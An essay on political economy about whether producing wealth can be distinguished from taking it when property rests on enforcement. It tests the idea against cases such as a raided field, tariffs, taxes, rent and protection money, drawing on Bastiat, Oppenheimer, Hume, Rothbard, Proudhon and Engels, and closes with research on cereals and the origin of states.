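# Production and expropriation: can they be separated when property rests on enforcement?

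## The question and seven cases that test it

People can acquire wealth by making and trading things or by taking what others have made. Economists and social theorists have drawn this distinction since at least the nineteenth century. In *The Physiology of Plunder*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat contrasted production with plunder, by which he meant using force or fraud to block free exchange and receive a service without rendering one. The German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer used "economic means" for one's own labour and its equivalent exchange for the labour of others, and "political means" for taking the labour of others without giving anything in return. Late in the twentieth century, the American economist Jack Hirshleifer complained in *The Dark Side of the Force* that his profession had studied production and exchange almost exclusively and neglected the taking of wealth.

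All of this assumes that an observer can tell taking from producing. But what counts as taking depends on who owns what, and ownership rests on locks, guards, courts and police. If force upholds property, then producers rely on force as well as takers, and something else has to distinguish the two.

### A field with two claimants

A farmer ploughs and sows a field and harvests the grain. One night a raider comes with armed men and carries it away. It seems clear, even without a theory, that the farmer produced the grain and the raider took it.

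The next case keeps the same raid, down to the number of sacks, but adds some history. Two generations ago, the raider's grandfather ploughed the same field, until the farmer's grandfather came with armed men of his own and drove him off. The raider can say that he is collecting a small part of what the farmer's family owes his. The farmer can answer that he has never harmed anyone, and that the grain, at least, is the product of his own work.

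Before the raid the farmer had possession, which is a matter of fact. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a person possesses a thing, whether or not he is touching it, when he is in a position to use it and to move, alter or destroy it as he pleases. This definition is imprecise because such power comes in degrees. Hume wrote that a wild boar caught in a snare is in the hunter's possession if it cannot escape, and then asked how to tell an impossible escape from an unlikely one.

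A property right, unlike mere possession, is a claim to exclude others from a thing, backed by someone who will enforce it. Enforcement is the force, or threat of force, that makes the claim effective, and it may come from the farmer himself, a watchman he hires or the state. Title is the history or rule that makes a holding rightfully someone's. A person can have possession without title. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, gives the example of a thief who controls a stolen purse but does not own it. A person can also have a property right without a good title, if the courts will defend an estate that his ancestors stole.

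The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out three classic positions on whether title can exist before anyone enforces it. Thomas Hobbes held that there is no property where no coercive power exists, since everyone has a right to everything. John Locke thought that people are entitled to what they have laboured to create, so long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others, and that government exists to protect that entitlement. Immanuel Kant thought that people can acquire things without a state, but only provisionally, until public law confirms the acquisition. In the case of the field, if no state existed in the grandfathers' day, the expulsion robbed nobody on Hobbes's view but was plain robbery on Locke's.

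If expropriation means only taking something from its holder without consent, one can recognise it without any theory of ownership. But in that sense a bailiff who seizes furniture for a debt also expropriates, and so does a woman who snatches her own purse back from a thief. Calling the raider a robber implies that the grain was rightfully the farmer's, which is a claim about title. Calling an exchange a sale also presupposes an answer about who owned the goods. In *Justice and Property Rights*, on the Mises Institute's site, the American libertarian economist Murray Rothbard imagines buying a hula hoop from a retailer and learning, just before he pays, that the retailer stole it. An economist who approves of free exchange can then approve only a purchase from the original owner.

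Hume saw that defining an owner as whoever justly holds a thing is circular if justice means respecting what others own. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* summarise his solution, which was to start with a convention. People agree to leave one another's possessions alone, and the ideas of property and injustice grow out of that agreement.

The convention still needs rules for deciding who has what. Hume supposed that people founding a society would let everyone keep what he already held. He thought the same rule would be ruinous once the society existed, because it would exclude restitution and reward every injustice. The raider, for example, would own the sacks as soon as he got them home. Hume therefore named four other sources of property: occupation (first possession), prescription (long possession), accession (ownership of whatever grows out of or attaches to one's property) and succession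 (inheritance). These rules yield different owners for the field. Occupation followed by succession favours the raider, if his grandfather really was the first to hold the land. Prescription favours the farmer, whose family has worked it ever since, and Hume believed that a title clear today will look doubtful in fifty years even if someone proves all the facts. Accession gives the crop to whoever owns the soil, so the farmer's labour alone does not settle who owns the grain.

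Rothbard wanted a rule that would hold however much time had passed. If a title began in crime and the victim or his heirs can be found, the property goes to them at once, without compensation to the present holder, according to a passage reproduced in *Rothbard on the Original Sin in Land Titles* (Kinsella 2014). If nobody can discover whether the title had a criminal origin, the current possessor keeps the property, according to an earlier part of the rule quoted by Mises Wire. Under this rule, the raider has a claim to the field if he can prove the expulsion and his own descent from the victim, but he is a thief if the records have burned.

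The argument also arises in real disputes over land. *You Stole Our Land* (2026) describes campaigns for restitution or reparation whose supporters find the common law of Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth inadequate, because its notion of open and exclusive possession fits badly with communal or nomadic uses of land. If the raider's grandfather had grazed herds on the field with his clan every summer instead of ploughing it, a common-law court might doubt that he had ever possessed it.

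### Four tests, and a missing comparison

Writers who distinguish production from expropriation have mostly looked for a feature of the transaction itself. Their four tests are whether there was force or fraud, whether the taker gave something in return, whether the holder consented, and whether total output rose or fell.

Bastiat's definition of plunder combines the test of force or fraud with the test of return, while Oppenheimer's uses only the test of return. Hume gave a practical argument for the consent test. He conceded that the rules of property often leave goods in the wrong hands, but argued that letting everyone seize by violence what he thinks suits him would destroy society, so goods should change hands by the owner's consent. The output test comes from Hirshleifer, who argues that production and exchange increase society's total wealth, while predation and conflict only redistribute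 it, minus whatever the struggle uses up.

A burglar fails on every count. In other cases any two of the tests can come apart:

- Force and return: a monopolist keeps rivals out by force and still delivers goods for the money, which is how Bastiat described monopoly.
- Fraud and consent: a merchant gives short weight to a customer who agreed to buy.
- Force and output: a strike can pass without violence, and Hirshleifer nonetheless classes it with conflict, as a contest over shares.
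- Return and consent: a government pays the full market price for a house whose owner refuses to sell.
- Return and output: a litigant pays a fair fee to a lawyer, who wins him money that merely moves from one pocket to another.
- Consent and output: the farmer's grandfather, who asked nobody's permission, may have grown twice as much on the field as the man he expelled.

The tests also depend on who has title to the property. The farmer's watchman and the raider both use force, so the force test has to identify who uses it wrongly, and that depends on who owns the grain. The consent test has the same problem, because it requires the consent of the purse's owner, not of the thief who holds it.

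Several of the tests also ask whether someone has gained or lost, which means comparing his situation with a baseline that users of the tests tend to leave unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by comparing an armed robber with a travel agent, both of whom make a proposal conditional on payment. A passer-by who refuses the robber ends up worse off than she would normally be, whereas a customer who refuses the travel agent goes without a holiday, as she would have done anyway. The comparison works because everybody knows what is normal, but it breaks down in an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave offers one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an improvement on what the slave has learned to expect, but it is a threat when compared with how anyone ought to treat him.

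Suppose the raider returns the next year and says he will leave the farmer in peace for half the crop. What we call this arrangement depends on the baseline we choose. It is extortion compared with last year's undisturbed harvest. But if the baseline is a history in which the farmer's grandfather stayed at home and the farmer has no field, the same terms resemble a lease, possibly at a low rent.

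### Seven cases

Burglary is the case everyone agrees on. A man breaks into a house and leaves with the silver. Any version of the distinction that doesn't count this as expropriation is useless, although even here we would want to know how the householder got the silver.

The force is harder to find in a tariff. A government charges a duty on foreign cloth, and domestic weavers raise their prices. The shopper pays willingly for the cloth, and officials threaten only the importer. Bastiat classed trade restrictions as a form of monopoly, and therefore of plunder. He added that custom can turn people into plunderers without their knowing or intending it, which would include a weaver who works twelve hours a day and thinks of himself as a producer.

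Two cases, a tax for police and a tax for transfers, belong together. A householder who refuses to pay the police tax faces a fine or prison. In exchange for his money, the police guard his door, whether or not he would have bought that service. The same official collects the transfer tax, in the same amount and under the same penalty, but the government gives the proceeds to somebody else. The payer gets nothing back directly, though he may draw on the scheme himself one day. Hirshleifer lists tax collectors among the adversaries against whom an investor has to protect his crop or factory, but this description fits the police tax poorly because that tax pays for part of the protection.

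Rent on conquered land is a legal version of the farmer's case. A landlord whose ancestors seized a valley leases it out in plots. The tenants sign freely and get good land for their money. The conquest is long past, so whether the arrangement still involves force depends on whether evicting a tenant who stops paying counts as force.

Another case is the wage of a landless worker when others own all the land within reach. A landowner offers him a wage, he accepts, and both do better than they would have without the bargain. Yet he needs the wage partly because the law will remove him from any field he tries to plant. The law professor Robert Hale built a general argument on this in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). *Are Markets Coercive?*, from the newsletter bleedingheartlibertarian, restates it briefly: property is a right to exclude, backed by the state's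 threat of force, and because exclusion limits what everyone else may do, property and the markets that depend on it are coercive throughout.

The last case is protection money. A gang collects money from a shopkeeper every week in exchange for not burning down his shop. Suppose the gang also keeps other gangs off the street more reliably than the police do. The shopkeeper and a householder who pays tax for the police are then both paying, under threat, for a service that benefits them. Anyone who wants to treat the two payments differently has to explain how they differ.

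### Three questions that people run together

One question is whether anyone can describe the line between making and taking, that is, state a rule that people of different politics would apply to the seven cases with the same results. Whether the line matters morally and whether it predicts harm are separate questions.

A description of how property works does not settle whether property is just. A person can accept Hale's description of wages and property without concluding that either is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think coercion is always unjustified, and Kant defended using force to stop interference with freedom. Zwolinski, who defends private property, grants that all property restricts the freedom of non-owners but adds that other moral gains may outweigh this. According to bleedingheartlibertarian, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal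 conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now quote Hale and treat his argument as an indictment of capitalism. That conclusion needs a further premise about which coercion is wrong. It is just as common to infer a right to property from a description alone. Zwolinski accuses Rothbard of inferring from a man's control of his body, and of the things he has worked on, that he has a right to them.

Whether taking does harm is a question about its effects, and the choice of test for what counts as taking can settle the answer in advance. Bastiat asserted that plunder always destroys part of the wealth it moves. If plunder means the use of force or fraud to get something for nothing, that is a factual claim, and evidence could count against it. But if taking is defined as whatever lowers or fails to raise total output, it is true by definition that taking makes a society no richer. Zwolinski makes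 a similar complaint about Rothbard, who defined freedom as the absence of any invasion of property rights and so made the claim that property promotes freedom a tautology.

Serious harm can also occur without expropriation. Zwolinski imagines a single owner who acquires entire cities through legitimate transactions and then dictates where the residents live and work and what they may read, much as an authoritarian government would. He does not predict that free markets would lead to this, but he points to the American company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where employers owned the houses, the shops, the schools and sometimes the currency.

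## Bastiat and the French liberals, 1803 to 1850: production and plunder

The contrast between producing wealth and taking it predates Bastiat. Jean-Baptiste Say, whose *Treatise on Political Economy* first appeared in 1803, built a theory of society on it with his followers Charles Comte and Charles Dunoyer, and the historian Augustin Thierry shared the theory. According to David M. Hart's note on the translation in *Collected Works of Bastiat. Vol. 2* (2012), the theory held that people could get wealth either by *industrie*, which covered farming, trade, factory work and services, or by coercion. It divided society into a class that lived by industrie, *les industrieux*, and a ruling class, or parasites, who lived by coercion. Hart's list of coercive means includes conquest, theft, slavery, subsidies, tariff protection and taxation. Bastiat adopted the vocabulary, but he did not think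 that every tax belonged on the list.

Bastiat came to the subject as a campaigner. He helped found the French free-trade association in 1846, edited its newspaper, entered parliament after the revolution of February 1848 and died at the end of 1850. He planned a history of plunder but never wrote it, so his theory is scattered across essays and pamphlets, and his definitions shift from one to the next.

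### Four forms of plunder

*The Physiology of Plunder* opens a collection that Bastiat published in January 1848. In the Econlib translation, he writes that there are only two ways of getting what life requires, production and plunder, and that plunder plays too large a part in human affairs for economists to leave it to the moralists. He then lists its main forms in roughly historical order. Hunters kill the people they defeat in war to have the hunting ground to themselves. Once men learn that labour makes the earth fruitful, they keep other men alive as slaves and take the harvest. Under theocracy, priests receive food, clothing and power in exchange for promises about the next world. Under monopoly, the seller still delivers something for the money, but the bargaining now involves force.

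Bastiat thought all four destroyed wealth as well as moving it. War ruins things of value, slavery wastes slaves' abilities, theocracy diverts people's energy to useless ends, and much of what a monopoly transfers is lost on the way. He called this an admirable law because he thought the waste would in time leave plunderers poorer than honest work would have. A war can cost more than the booty is worth, and slaves can cost a master more than hired hands.

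His own example of sugar weakens this optimism. He argued that competition from free labour would lower the price of sugar and make slaves less profitable, and that American slavery would have collapsed long before if European laws had not kept sugar dear. One kind of plunder was therefore propping up another, and the waste had stopped neither. A loss to society need not be a loss to the plunderer, who has reason to stop only when his own costs exceed his takings. Bastiat came closer to this view in *The Law* (June 1850; revised translation, Liberty Fund, 2018). He wrote that plunder prevails wherever it is less burdensome than work, and ends when it becomes more burdensome or more dangerous. The law ought to make plunder harder or riskier than work, but the people who make the laws often profit from plunder.

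### The definition and the tariff

Bastiat defines plunder as taking something by force or fraud without giving a service in return. Both conditions are necessary, because either one alone would include acts that are not plunder. A beggar gives nothing in return for a coin but does not force anyone to hand it over, and a householder who throws out an intruder uses force but takes nothing.

The tariff, Bastiat's favourite case, fits the definition less well than he supposed. In *Taxation and Legal Plunder in the Thought of Frédéric Bastiat* (2009), the philosopher Christopher Todd Meredith quotes an editorial of November 1847 in which a French shopkeeper forbids another Frenchman to buy Belgian cloth, so that the man will have to come to his shop. "You will lose four francs, but I shall gain two," he explains. Bastiat thought this immoral whether the shopkeeper used force himself or relied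 on the law.

In these figures the buyer loses four francs, the seller gains two, and nobody gains the other two. The treasury does not get them, since it collects no duty on cloth that never crosses the border. Presumably they pay for the extra labour and materials that French weavers need to make the same cloth.

The seller has no reason to mind this waste. Suppose the buyer makes hats and obtains a ban on Belgian hats on the same terms. Each man now gains two francs as a seller and loses four as a buyer, so each ends up two francs worse off. But neither can gain by giving up his own ban while the other keeps his, because he would then lose the full four. Bastiat saw that a single monopoly always enriches its holder, so other trades demand their own, until everyone expects to draw more from a market that contains less. The foreword to liberalstudies.ca's *The Law* (2014) credits him with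 anticipating what economists now call rent-seeking.

Read literally, the definition does not cover the shopkeeper, since he does render a service by providing the buyer with cloth, but Bastiat plainly meant to include him. In a July 1848 version, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Further Aspects of Bastiat's Thought*, plunder means using force or fraud to distort the equivalence of services to one's own profit. This covers the shopkeeper, who charges more for his cloth than he could if the buyer were free to go elsewhere.

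The new version needs a measure of equivalence, and Bastiat found it in free bargaining. In a passage that Meredith cites, he wrote that the idea of value entered the world when one man proposed an exchange of favours to another, who agreed. Two services are then equivalent if the parties would freely swap them. The four francs are the difference between what the buyer pays now and what he would have paid if nobody had stopped him from trading with the Belgian.

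Bastiat thus compared people's actual position with a baseline, the position they would occupy under free exchange. But that comparison assumes that the shopkeeper, the buyer and the Belgian each own what they bring to market.

### Property before law

Bastiat argued for that assumption in *The Law*. People stay alive by applying their faculties to the things around them, he reasoned, and property comes from this activity. Property therefore existed before laws, and people made laws to protect it. Each person may defend his life, freedom and property by force. Several people may join together to do so more regularly, and law is simply this joint defence. He concluded that citizens acting through the law may not use force for any purpose that would be wrong for each of them alone.

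Bastiat knew that many educated Frenchmen believed the reverse, that law creates property, and he blamed their schooling in the classics. According to Meredith, he thought the Romans regarded property as whatever their state said it was because they lived by conquest and slave labour.

Bastiat used the argument about joint defence to derive a test for what he called legal plunder, as opposed to the plunder that the penal code already punishes. The test is whether a law takes from some people what belongs to them and gives it to others to whom it does not belong, and whether it benefits one citizen at the expense of others by an act that citizen could not perform himself without committing a crime.

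A tariff fails Bastiat's test because a shopkeeper who used a musket to turn back Belgian cloth at the frontier would be a criminal. A tax that funds transfers also fails, because a man who takes his neighbour's money to help a third person has robbed the neighbour, however needy the third person is. Bastiat's list of legal plunder included subsidies, progressive taxation, free education, public assistance and the right to a job.

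Bastiat saw three possibilities for a society: the few plunder the many, everyone plunders everyone else, or nobody plunders anybody. France before 1848, with its narrow electorate, had the first. He feared that the wider suffrage that followed would bring the second, and he had beggars make a fairly good case for it. They say that they pay tax on their wine, salt and tobacco, and that part of the money subsidizes people richer than they are, so they want the vote and a share of the plunder too. He thought the United States came closest to limiting its laws to protecting people and property, but he wrote in 1850 that its two exceptions, slavery and the tariff, might break up the Union.

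The test is useful because we judge an official act as if a private person had done it, and many privileges look worse that way. But it cannot settle who owns what, because the test itself uses the word "belongs". It also depends on what counts as a crime. If a crime is a breach of the existing penal code, legislators can change the result by changing the code, so Bastiat must have meant an act that would be wrong even if no statute forbade it.

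On that reading, the test rules out more than he wanted. If a man patrolled a street at night, billed every household in the morning and locked up anyone who refused to pay, his neighbours would call this extortion, even if the patrol had kept burglars away. The same reasoning would make the tax for police legal plunder.

### A hundred sous for a policeman

Bastiat treated the police tax as an exchange. In *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, also from 1850, a taxpayer named James Goodfellow pays a hundred sous to a government official. If the official does something really useful for him, Bastiat wrote, this is exactly like paying a shoemaker a hundred sous for a pair of shoes. If Goodfellow gets nothing, he might as well have given the money to a thief. In an older translation on Mises Daily, where the taxpayer is James B., Bastiat requires anyone who proposes a new office to show that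 it is worth as much to James as it costs him, without counting the living it provides for the official and his suppliers.

This put Bastiat between two opinions he thought mistaken. Some of his contemporaries praised taxes as a dew that brings industry to life, because they looked only at the people who received the money. Say had looked only at those who paid, and concluded that whatever the government consumes is lost to everybody.

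Bastiat's definition of plunder requires both force and the lack of a fair return. Goodfellow pays the police tax under threat, but he gets a patrol for his money. If the patrol is worth the tax, the tax is not plunder by this definition.

Bastiat derived equivalence from free bargaining, and Goodfellow has not bargained, so it is hard to tell whether the state's service is worth its price. *The Physiology of Plunder* acknowledges that a private customer can refuse an exchange or go elsewhere, whereas the taxpayer has to accept what the state supplies at the price it sets, and so almost entirely lacks the protection of a negotiated price. The usual tax schedules don't help, because they follow income or property rather than the value of what each person receives. Meredith quotes a still larger concession from *Economic Harmonies*, Bastiat's unfinished treatise: if the state really wanted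 to charge each citizen what its services were worth to him, there would be little point in taking those services away from private enterprise. Bastiat's account of value therefore gives us every reason to believe Goodfellow if he says he would rather have had the shoes.

The exchange theory also allows services that Bastiat wanted to exclude. The payer gets something from a compulsory pension scheme, or from a state school that his children attend. To exclude these services, Bastiat needed a limit on force itself. He argued that government acts only through force and that only legitimate defence can justify force, so the state may compel people to pay for public safety and little else. Meredith notes one addition, the upkeep of public property such as rivers and roads. Bastiat thought that a single direct tax, in proportion to each household's property, could pay for all of it. This proposal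 is odd given his complaint that proportional taxes ignore the value of services, though it makes more sense if the main service is guarding property.

Poor relief falls outside these limits, and Bastiat's formula for it was "legal justice, private charity". Yet in 1848 he agreed that the state should set aside some resources to help unfortunate people in extraordinary circumstances. Meredith regards this as a possible inconsistency, and it is hard to see how such help could count as defence.

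The argument from defence does not fully justify even the police. If I may throw an intruder out of my house, I may hire a guard to do it for me. Meredith accepts this but finds it unclear how this right allows anyone to set up a monopoly of protection and make every resident buy from it. My right to hire a guard does not include a right to make my neighbour pay part of the guard's wages. Meredith then raises the case of protection money paid to a Mafia gang that does keep its rivals away, and presumes that Bastiat would not have accepted the racket as legitimate. But if the protection is worth its price, neither the exchange theory nor the appeal to defence gives a reason to condemn it.

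Bastiat might have answered that nobody's property is safe without a single armed authority, so the tax is a measure of defence. Meredith suggests this reply and finds something like it in Say, who held that the social order guaranteeing property comes before property. But Say also called every tax a violation of property, even one the nation had consented to, and called any tax beyond the indispensable minimum plunder. Bastiat approved of this passage only with reservations, because he denied that a government that keeps to its proper task takes away any liberty.

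That denial is hard to accept on behalf of a householder who would rather guard his own door. Necessity is also not unique to the state. In a town without police, a gang that kept order would be the indispensable authority, and its weekly collection might be the indispensable minimum.

The remaining difference between the gang and the state is who sets the price. Under representative government, the people are supposed to decide through their deputies which services they want and what they will pay. Bastiat believed this would work in the long run but admitted it had not worked yet, partly because voters kept electing officials to decide how much power officials should have. By his count, nine million of France's thirty-six million inhabitants could vote. Even for those nine million, voting is a weak substitute for being able to refuse an offer, and modern arguments about taxation are still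 about how much voting can justify.

### Proudhon and the price of a loan

Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the French socialist and anarchist, rejected Bastiat's line between production and plunder. In *What Is Property?* (1840) he had written that "property is theft". By property he meant the owner's power to draw an income from land or capital that other people put to work. He was not objecting to a peasant who keeps the crop he grows. If Proudhon was right, the landlord and the lender, whom Bastiat placed among the producers, were plunderers.

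Bastiat and Proudhon debated the matter over the winter of 1849 to 1850, with interest on loans as the test. According to the introductory note to *Gratuité du crédit*, Bastiat's pamphlet *Capital and Rent* had made an impression on workers and divided some of the socialists, so Proudhon's newspaper, *La Voix du Peuple*, attacked it. Bastiat asked to reply, and Proudhon took over from the writer of the original article. After thirteen letters Proudhon declared the debate closed and published the collection. Bastiat then published his own edition, adding a fourteenth letter.

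In *Capital and Rent* a carpenter makes a plane and lends it to another carpenter for a year. The lender asks for a new plane at the end of the year, plus a plank as interest. Bastiat regarded this as an exchange of services. The lender gives up a year's use of his tool, and the borrower would not agree unless the plane was worth more to him than the plank.

Proudhon accepted more of this than his slogan would suggest. In his exchange with Bastiat, published as *Interest and Principal*, he granted that a loan is a service, that services have a value, and that a loan should therefore have a price. But he objected that a professional lender deprives himself of nothing, since he lends what he does not need. He also wrote that interest was legitimate when one citizen did another a service by lending to him, but ceased to be so once society could organise free credit for everybody. In the opening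 letter of the exchange, the revolution of 1848 was to end with workers taking over the function of the capitalist.

Bastiat answered that people should be free to lend on whatever terms they could agree, which is different from a right to borrow for nothing. Benjamin Tucker, the American anarchist who translated the letters in 1879, gave hostile headings to the one of 6 January 1850, reproduced in *The Bastiat-Proudhon Debate on Interest*. In them he notes that Bastiat recommended free trade and free banking, complains of his "ceaseless contrast" between liberty of credit and gratuity of credit, and accuses him of confusing the labour of producing capital with the labour of lending it. The accusation has some point, because the carpenter worked to make the plane but did no further work to earn the plank he received for lending it. Bastiat's case therefore has to rest on what the lender gives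 up by waiting. A few months later, in *The Law*, Bastiat listed free credit as a form of legal plunder.

Bastiat and Proudhon both judged a loan by whether the lender returned a service for what he received, but they disagreed because they used different baselines. Bastiat compared the borrower with a carpenter who has no plane, while Proudhon compared him with one who could borrow a plane free of charge from an institution that society had yet to build. The plank is a fair price on the first comparison and a toll on the second. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether free credit is possible, and on that point Bastiat had the stronger argument. Even if the credit is called free, someone has to go without the plane while the borrower uses it, and someone has to bear the loss if he never returns it.

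Proudhon's argument about land was stronger. He wrote that a Roman patrician who did not farm his own estate used slaves to cultivate it, and that the law tied these slaves to the soil. If ground rent began this way, it came from what Bastiat himself called plunder.

Bastiat answered the complaint that landowners charge others for the gifts of nature. He argued in the part of *Economic Harmonies* published in January 1850, which Liberty Fund quotes, that property extends only to value, and that value comes from services. In his view, sunlight and rain remain free to everyone, and the owner can charge only for work such as clearing and draining the ground.

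This reply does little to defend the landlord of a conquered valley, because his ancestors drove out the people who had cleared and drained it. Bastiat called both conquest and feudal dues plunder. Yet *The Law* defines plunder as taking wealth, without consent or compensation, from "the person who has acquired it", and a man who inherits a valley has acquired it in the ordinary sense of the word. Liberty Fund's editors, paraphrasing Bastiat, write "justly acquired" instead. Under that wording, whether the landlord's tenants are paying for a service or being plundered depends on how his family got the land.

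## Oppenheimer and the conquest theory of property, 1878 to 1927

Bastiat thought that people make and own things before anyone plunders them. In the 1870s the Berlin philosopher Eugen Dühring, whose socialism was winning followers among German Social Democrats, argued nearly the reverse. He held that political force comes first in history, that economic dependence is only its effect, and that existing property is "property founded on force". His model was Robinson Crusoe enslaving Friday, sword in hand. On this view, landlords and employers live off a milder form of that first enslavement.

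Friedrich Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring*, published as a book in 1878, that force is the means and economic gain is the aim. Crusoe gains from enslaving Friday only if Friday produces more than his upkeep requires. Crusoe also needs tools and materials for Friday to work with, and food to keep him alive, and somebody has to produce these things first. Somebody has to produce Crusoe's sword as well. If Crusoe may simply find one, Engels wrote, then Friday may turn up one morning with a loaded revolver. The side with better weapons wins, and those weapons have to be manufactured. Engels argued that firearms defeated the armoured knights because the towns had the industry and the money to make them.

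Engels went further and claimed that force can change who possesses a thing but cannot create private property, since a robber can only take what already belongs to someone. This is too strong, because a robber needs only a victim who possesses something, whether or not the victim has a property right to it. Grain and swords do have to be produced before anyone can take them, but nobody produced the land. Engels pointed to villagers on the Mosel who were peacefully dividing their common fields because private plots suited them better. But they could agree on a division only because they already held the fields against everyone else.

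He also argued that wage labour could have arisen without any force. He thought that even if all property had begun in the owner's own work, and people had exchanged only equal values ever since, the growth of production and trade would still have left a small class with the means of production and the majority with nothing.

Karl Marx had given a different history in *Capital Volume One*, where he wrote that conquest, enslavement, robbery and murder played the great part. He mocked economists who traced wealth to a frugal elite and poverty to lazy rascals, and compared their story to the doctrine of original sin. He called the starting point of capitalism original accumulation, which English translations usually render as "primitive accumulation". This was the process that separated producers from the means of production, above all by driving peasants off the soil, and England was the classic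 case. It left workers free in the double sense that nobody owned them and they had no means of production of their own. Marx and Engels can both be right if Engels was describing how capitalism could have come about and Marx how it did. Oppenheimer accepted the part that Marx gave to force, and set out to prove that the peaceful route was impossible.

### Two means to one end

In *The State*, first published in German in 1908, Oppenheimer wrote that people can satisfy their needs by work or by robbery. He wanted terms that did not suggest crime and prison, because robbery by land and sea had been an honoured trade for much of history. He therefore called one's own labour and its exchange for an equivalent the "economic means", and "the unrequited appropriation of the labor of others" the "political means".

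Oppenheimer wrote of "forcible" appropriation just before these definitions, but left the word out of the definitions themselves. The definitions require exchange to be "equivalent", so an exchange that two people agree to counts as economic means only if what they exchange is also equal in value. Bastiat needed no separate test of equality, because he treated services as equivalent whenever free people would swap them. Oppenheimer had another standard in mind, since in a later chapter he describes the ruling class of a modern state as the people who acquire more of the total product than they have contributed. Applying this standard requires measuring contributions, and hours of work are a poor unit for comparing a surgeon's contribution with a porter's.

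Oppenheimer thought earlier writers had missed that both means serve the same purpose, which is to get things to consume. He blamed this confusion for Marx's habit of calling slavery an "economic category" and force an "economic force". Engels reasoned similarly about Crusoe, concluding that the relationship was fundamentally economic because Crusoe wanted an economic benefit. For Oppenheimer, Crusoe wants the same thing as any farmer but gets it in a different way.

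### From the bear to the bee-keeper

Oppenheimer agreed with Engels on one point. He wrote that no state can arise until the economic means has created goods that somebody can carry off. Hunters therefore live in practical anarchy, and so do peasants who till the ground by hand. Such a peasant takes as much land as he needs, and his neighbour owns nothing that he lacks. He also could not keep a stolen harvest for long. Oppenheimer cites a report that peasants in Central Africa had to brew their extra grain into beer quickly or lose it.

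In Oppenheimer's account, the impulse to conquer came from herdsmen. A large herd needs more workers than one family can supply, so a herdsman gains more by putting a captive to work than by killing him. Herdsmen also make good soldiers because they are well fed, mobile and used to moving camp in strict order. Hunters flee to the mountains when herdsmen attack, but peasants stay with their fields and end up paying tribute.

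Oppenheimer distinguished six stages in this process and acknowledged that many states had skipped some of them. In the first, the herdsmen kill, burn and loot. In the second, they realize that a dead peasant cannot plough and a felled fruit tree will not bear. They still arrive armed, but take only the surplus and leave the peasant his house, his tools and enough food to last until the next harvest. Oppenheimer compared the early raider to a bear that destroys a beehive to rob it, and the later one to a bee-keeper who leaves the bees enough honey for the winter. (The American economist Mancur Olson later called a similar figure the stationary bandit.) In the third stage, the peasants bring the surplus to the herdsmen's tents as tribute, which spares the peasants the murders and burnt farmhouses and frees the herdsmen to subjugate other people.

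The herdsmen next move onto their peasants' territory, partly to keep rival raiders out and partly to keep the peasants from changing masters. In the fifth stage they start to judge quarrels between villages, because feuds interfere with work. The Incas, for example, kept an official at the court of each native chief. Finally the two peoples intermarry, come to share a language and a religion, and regard themselves as one nation.

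Tribute fits the definition of political means less well once the herdsmen protect the village. They drive off other raiders and bring back kidnapped women and children, so the peasants receive something for their grain. Oppenheimer (1927), in *The Idolatry of the State*, answered that communities had defended their territory and kept internal justice before any conqueror arrived, and that the state only took over these tasks. On this account, the peasants give up grain for services they had already provided for themselves. But *The State* describes the same peasants as undisciplined levies who lose to the herdsmen in the long run. If that is right, protection from other raiders was worth something, and only part of the tribute was taken without return. Estimating that part requires knowing how the village would have fared alone.

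Critics attacked the claim that every state began in conquest. Several ethnologists listed societies that had governments but no classes. Oppenheimer replied in a preface of 1922 that every human group has some authority to settle disputes, and that by "the state" he meant only the domination of one class over others. He was entitled to use the word that way, but he also defined the state as an institution that a victorious group forces on a defeated one, which rules out a state without conquest by definition. Evidence can test the separate claim that class rule never grew up within a single people. He conceded that historical proof was impossible because the beginnings of history are unknown, and relied on a deduction about land instead. One of his own footnotes quotes the ethnologist Ernst Grosse on the warlike cultivators of Fiji, Dahomey and Ashanti, who do not fit easily with his account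 of peaceful peasants conquered by herdsmen.

### Grain, cassava and the tax collector

Economists have since tested the part of the theory about goods worth taking. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the rise of the first states depended on the kind of crop, not the size of the harvest. This challenges the usual explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, that farming raised output and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Farmers reap cereals in one season and have to store them for the rest of the year. Stored grain keeps well and packs a lot of energy into little weight, so a collector can seize it and cart it to a distant court. Cassava, by contrast, stays in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest.

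Mayshar and colleagues argue that the surplus need not exist before the tax. Suppose a hundred farmers grow exactly a hundred rations a year and eat them all. A collector starts taking grain, and over time the population falls to sixty-four. Each farmer now has more land, so together they might grow eighty rations. They eat sixty-four, and the collector can take the other sixteen every year without reducing the population further. These numbers are only an illustration, but the argument does depend on output per farmer rising as the land empties. Engels was right that Crusoe could not live off Friday unless Friday grew more than he ate, but it does not follow that a whole society must have grown a surplus before anyone could tax it.

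Their formal model adds bandits. Farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can tax or loot, and cereals, which both tax collectors and bandits can take. A state can exist only if its tax revenue covers the fixed cost of keeping the bandits away. Cereals must therefore be much more productive than tubers, since otherwise farmers plant tubers and there is little to tax.

The first test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's database of more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies. Mayshar and colleagues asked whether societies that lived on cereals had more levels of political authority. A simple comparison could mislead, because rulers may have made their subjects grow grain. The researchers therefore used soil and climate data to calculate how far cereals could outyield roots and tubers in each place, and relied only on the crop differences that this advantage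 predicts. They found that growing cereals considerably increased hierarchy, but detected no effect from the productivity of the land. Societies that lived on roots were about as hierarchical as societies that did not farm. Where the data covered taxes, cereal growers also bore heavier taxes.

The *Atlas* mostly describes the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, long after the first states formed, and it over-represents isolated societies with little hierarchy. A second dataset covers the territories of 159 present-day countries at fifty-year intervals. In the year 450, states were more common where cereals had the larger advantage. The correlation between fertile land and hierarchy disappeared once the researchers accounted for that advantage.

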